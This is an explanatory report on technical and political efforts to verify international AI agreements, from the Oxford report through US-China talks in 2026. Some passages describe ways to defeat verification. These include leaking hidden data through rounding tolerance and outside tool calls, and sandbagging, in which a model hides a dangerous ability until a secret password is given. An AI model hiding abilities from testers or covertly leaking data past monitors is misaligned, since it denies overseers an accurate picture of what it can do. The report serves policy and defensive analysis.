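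The scheme can show what happened in a declared data center, but a state could train the forbidden model somewhere else and present a clean record. Cankaya and colleagues' design does not cover undeclared hardware. Finding it would depend on satellites, spies, chip registries and data on electricity use. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two sides could compare the Prover's records of its power grid with the Verifier's estimates inside a confidential system. Even then, the Verifier might design its questions to learn where the Prover's major power users are.

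Some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. Harack and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND study which found that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained effort by the world's most capable attackers. They add that nobody believes any civilian AI data center is robust against a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. The neutral data center would be an obvious target because it would hold valuable secrets, at least briefly. Harack and colleagues recommend open designs and cash rewards for anyone who finds flaws, but they expect robust security to take years of intense work.

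A cheat could also hide information in a model's ordinary answers. Computers that repeat an AI calculation often get slightly different results because of rounding, so a Verifier has to tolerate small deviations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token (a word or part of a word). In the worst case, where the cheat controls every answer, a data center with 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would largely prevent this, and recent work by AI developers suggests that it is possible with little loss of speed.

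A model may also deliberately do worse than it can on a test, which is known as sandbagging. For example, a developer could train it to hide a dangerous ability until someone types a secret password, so testers without the password might miss it. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open challenges in testing models. The training record might reveal the deception, but only if the tests detected the data that taught the model to hide the ability.

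The scheme cannot, on its own, cover AI that uses outside tools. When a model searches the web or runs a program on another company's server, part of the work happens outside the perimeter. The neutral data center cannot reliably repeat that part, and the exchanges can carry hidden data in both directions. In 2025, Harack and colleagues noted that some AI systems already relied heavily on the internet. Such systems are now common, so this limitation affects much of the AI use that states might want to regulate. It is less of a problem for training that happens entirely inside the data center.

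Finally, the scheme depends on sound cryptography. Harack and colleagues expect that states will have to replace some algorithms because quantum computers could break them, and that the replacements will add little to the cost. In August 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first three standards for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. Browsers such as Chrome and messaging apps such as Signal and iMessage already use algorithms of this kind, which suggests that replacements will be available.

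Replacing a cryptographic algorithm does not protect records already made with the old one. If a hash function fails before the Verifier has checked a commitment, the Prover may be able to substitute false data. Harack and colleagues suggest making each commitment with several hash functions, so that a forger would have to break them all. That would not stop a rival from reading encrypted files it had already copied if the encryption later failed. A Prover may also want a long delay before checking to protect its secrets, but this leaves more time for someone to break the hash functions.

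## Reception and later work, July 2025 to December 2026

Published criticism of the Oxford report is hard to find. Most later writers address the same question without discussing the report's scheme. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), for example, lists the report in its references but does not discuss it. Ben Harack, the Oxford report's lead author, made the fullest use of it in an article of April 2026. The lack of criticism is only weak evidence that the scheme is sound, because so few people work on AI verification. Tom Milton, who runs the engineering firm Amodo, estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026) that about 15 engineers worldwide work on it full time.

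Many people who write about verification have worked together. Aaron Scher, a co-author of the Oxford report, co-wrote an earlier study at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of extinction from advanced AI. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford report and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the RAND study of July 2025. Harack, Scher and Scher's MIRI co-author, Lisa Thiergart, commented on the RAND study, according to its acknowledgements. Agreement among these three studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among studies by three unconnected groups would be.

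### The MIRI and RAND studies

MIRI's study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), is usually dated June 2025, but according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) it first appeared in November 2024, eight months before the Oxford report. It examines how states could check where AI chips are, whether anyone is using them for large training runs, and whether the results of a model's safety tests are authentic. Scher and Thiergart chose these three goals to show the range of methods, not because they thought them the most desirable. They also allow that an agreement may be unnecessary if the United States can keep its lead through export controls and very strong security for its models.

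Mauricio Baker, who wrote the 2023 study of nuclear lessons, led the RAND study. It draws on 18 expert interviews and proposes six layers of verification with largely different weaknesses. One layer uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs.

All three research teams treat chips as the best thing to count and inspect, and combine several imperfect checks. None thinks a complete system is ready. They differ on how much to rely on people. Harack and colleagues say that interviews, whistleblowers and similar methods could start fairly quickly and run alongside technical checks, but are too unreliable and pose too great a risk to secrets to be the only way of verifying an agreement. Three of the six layers of verification that Baker's team proposes rely on people. Scher and Thiergart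 go further and argue that physical access, such as inspections of data centers, can often replace technology that does not exist yet.

This affects how long states would have to wait before they could verify an agreement. Harack and colleagues expect that rules on data centers could become checkable within a few years of serious effort. The RAND study is more cautious. It concludes that states could "eventually" verify compliance, but that some of the necessary technology has yet to be built or stress-tested. Scher and Thiergart think the wait depends more on how much access governments will grant.

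The studies also assume different kinds of agreement. RAND considers only AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips, whereas the Oxford report assumes that a cheater could spread the work across many small sites and that a treaty might cover military secrets. If an agreement covered only large commercial developers, human inspectors might be acceptable, and MIRI's approach could be the quickest. An agreement that also covered militaries would probably have to wait until the verification technology is ready.

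Scher later co-wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which applies verification to a specific treaty. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping existing safe uses available. The coalition would limit the number of calculations in a training run and track chips to enforce the limit. A government could accept the Oxford report's technical findings and still reject this treaty.

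### Harack's restatement

*AI Verification* (Harack 2026), an article for the law and security site Lawfare, keeps the 2025 report's technical scheme but broadens the case for it. The report was mainly about relations between states, but Harack now argues that verification would also help companies sell AI. For instance, a company could prove that it deletes customers' data, or that customers are using the model they paid for. The same equipment might show compliance with company standards, national laws and international agreements, which would make each cheaper to follow.

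Harack also says that existing confidential computing is probably good enough to use now for work of low to medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. It is not good enough for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to resist a determined attack by a power like the United States or China. Protecting those secrets requires new technology, and Harack still wants cryptographic commitments and a neutral data center for them.

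Harack's main new evidence is a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. All participants could inspect the code before it ran on private data from more than one organization, and none had to reveal its data to the others. He says this approach could work at scale today. The demonstration shows that the basic exchange works between willing organizations, but it provides little evidence about a Prover who controls the building and is trying to cheat.

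The commercial argument is also stronger for the first stage than for the second. A business may pay for proof that its supplier deletes data, but it has little reason to pay for a facility that could keep out a foreign intelligence service. Governments would probably have to fund such a facility. The article does not discuss AI-enabled weapons, where the 2025 report's conclusions were least hopeful.

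### Borrowing tools from nuclear inspectors

Krawec examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge a state's nuclear program and asks whether each could have an AI counterpart. She rates each tool on technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political interest and how soon it could be ready. She takes no side on whether an "IAEA for AI" should exist, an idea many writers have dismissed because AI and nuclear technology are so different.

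She gives a high rating to a public database modeled on the IAEA's Open Source Information System. The IAEA's system collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard the entries by hand. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without permission from any government or company. She gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting by AI developers. Developers already publish "system cards" that describe a model's abilities and risks, and could add reports of misuse or the detailed results of attempts to break their safeguards.

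Krawec gives a low rating to itemized lists of all the hardware in each data center, because they would require a central body with the power to demand them. This is a difficulty for the Oxford scheme, which begins with inspectors confirming what machines a data center contains. The best reply is that two states could exchange such lists under a treaty between them, without a worldwide agency. Harack and colleagues also suggest that states, alone or in small groups, begin tracking chips and chipmaking equipment and widen the effort later.

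The database could not show what a known data center computes, but it might help find undeclared sites, a major gap in the Oxford scheme. The IAEA gains confidence by comparing what states declare, what its inspectors find and what outside sources report. Krawec recommends the same for AI, along with an international research program on verification, perhaps within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

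### Daley's warning from arms control

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance every training run above a certain size. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access when it found a discrepancy. The agreement would give each side warning without capping what either builds, which Daley considers a weaker bargain but still a useful one.

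Even this modest agreement could run into trouble, because each extra piece of evidence may expose something valuable, while withholding it leaves doubt. Better AI tools would help inspectors catch cheating, but also infer more secrets from the same records. Political opponents at home could use any remaining doubt to demand more access, which would expose more secrets. Daley points to the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not the results of technical calculations. The treaty the two sides signed that year left out underground tests.

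The Oxford scheme offers the best reply, because its automated tests would report only a result, and an analyst cannot draw inferences from records that never leave the neutral data center. Harack adds that people can inspect a program in full and design it to retain nothing, which they cannot do with a human inspector. But this only partly answers Daley, because sensors and network traffic can still leak information, and the search for undeclared sites needs evidence from outside the neutral data center. Governments would also have to decide how much doubt to accept.

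Daley raises a problem that better equipment would not solve. If a large enough lead in AI gives lasting dominance, the leader has no reason to accept monitoring. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a state complies because the other side would eventually stop cooperating if it cheated. That threat no longer works, however patient the state is, if cheating gives it a lead large enough to leave it as well off after discovery as it would have been under the agreement. Inspectors would have to catch the violation before it produced the lead.

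Daley assumes that both states want some restraint but does not try to prove it. The forecast by Harack and colleagues also depends on political will. Neither can say whether the leading AI power would see enough benefit in an agreement.

### A paper by American, Chinese and European authors

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organizes international dialogues on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. Isabella Duan, a co-author of the Oxford report, listed the Forum as her affiliation in 2025, but none of the Oxford authors wrote this paper. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the United States and China can cooperate. They draw lessons from past cooperation, then examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, an inspector could test the claim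 "this data center ran only approved models", but "our models are safe" is too vague.

Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches that could support one another, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The Oxford scheme seems to draw on all three, since it uses human inspectors, cryptographic commitments and monitoring hardware. They also consider how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust, because a device designed entirely in one country may look like a spying tool to the other.

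A skeptic could object that agreement among scholars does not bind governments, and that the hardest choices concern access to real chips and data. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry. Their paper's main contribution may be political, since it shows that Chinese and Western specialists can discuss verification in shared terms.

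### What governments and international bodies have done

International organizations have endorsed the general idea of verification. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, describes it as a foundation for trust, accountability and enforcement. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board has also issued a brief on verifying the most advanced AI. Such documents can put verification on diplomats' agendas, but they do not supply inspectors or require states to admit them.

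Funding and staffing have lagged behind. Milton estimates that by August 2026 the world had spent less than £15 million, and perhaps as little as £5 million, on technical research into AI verification for international agreements. He counted fewer than a dozen projects. He acknowledges that Amodo would gain from more public spending. He urged the UK's AI Security Institute to create a verification team, test existing prototypes and make grants. He also suggested experiments in British data centers, modeled on the mock weapons inspections that Britain held at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990.

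Australia is in a similar position. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) reports that the country's AI Safety Institute has 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years but no explicit mandate for verification. A separate office handles nuclear and chemical checks and has no link to the institute. The article calls for a joint research program and argues that a country without leading AI companies makes a better inspector, because it has none of its own to favor and less use for a rival's secrets. It concedes that China would not see an American ally as neutral. The same objection would apply if Australia offered to host the Oxford report's neutral data center.

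Some pressure for public funding comes from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, according to Milton, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. According to Amodo, government money pays for the team that tries to defeat the checks at Lucid Computing's test site.

### The United States and China in 2026

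China and the United States set up a new official dialogue on AI in 2026 but announced no system for checking commitments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal result of the May summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, while Washington initially issued no similar statement. In September, Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

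Later that month both governments confirmed the dialogue in nearly identical words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. They agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet again by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but it would not let either side verify what the other said.

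Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters account, quotes two versions of the commitment: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The second version would leave out many smaller decisions. Bessent also mentioned other safeguards but did not specify them.

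The Chinese state news agency's account was more general and did not mention an agreement on military decisions. In the text reproduced in China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Neither account provides for inspections, records or any other form of checking. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

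Human approval would be very hard to check, because it takes place inside a military chain of command and a state would not want a rival to see the records. The Oxford report's idea of locking in the contents of weapons logs for review years later comes closest to a solution. But a log might show that an officer pressed a button without showing whether the officer had time to judge the machine's advice.

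### Progress on the seven research priorities

The Oxford report lists seven directions for research as necessary, and later work can be compared with that list. Companies and governments may have done more than the public record shows.

| Priority | Done since July 2025 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test the limits of confidential computing, especially against the best attackers | OpenMined and its partners ran checks on private data, and academics broke protections on common server processors | A version shown to withstand a great power |
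| Build network hardware that issues cryptographic commitments | Amodo tested the hashing step and began a pilot with network taps | A device that both sides trust and that works across a large data center |
| Collect methods for inspecting and monitoring data center hardware | Lucid Computing opened its test site, and early research on power use suggests a way to recognize training | Physical security good enough to convince a hostile state |
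| Draw up a roadmap to a neutral data center | Engineers have worked on parts of the problem, such as wiping memory | A known public plan for the whole facility |
| Explore movable data centers for militaries | No known public project | Tests of whether monitoring can work without revealing the location |
| Verify finished chips, or make chips jointly | Cankaya and colleagues designed a traffic recorder that needs no processor trusted by both sides | A known demonstration of joint production |
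| Test whether models, training data, code and user exchanges follow rules | Amodo's pilot repeats computations to check declared results | Serious attempts to defeat these checks, and reliable tests for hidden abilities |

The most visible progress is on tasks that a small company can start with equipment it can buy. Amodo, for example, can put network taps on a rack of chips in its own building. Deciding where a neutral data center should stand, or persuading an army to put its computers in monitored containers, requires governments, preferably rival ones working together. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in this way in their Joint Verification Experiment, when each helped measure the other's nuclear tests. Milton proposes that governments and AI companies hold similar experiments for AI in 2027.
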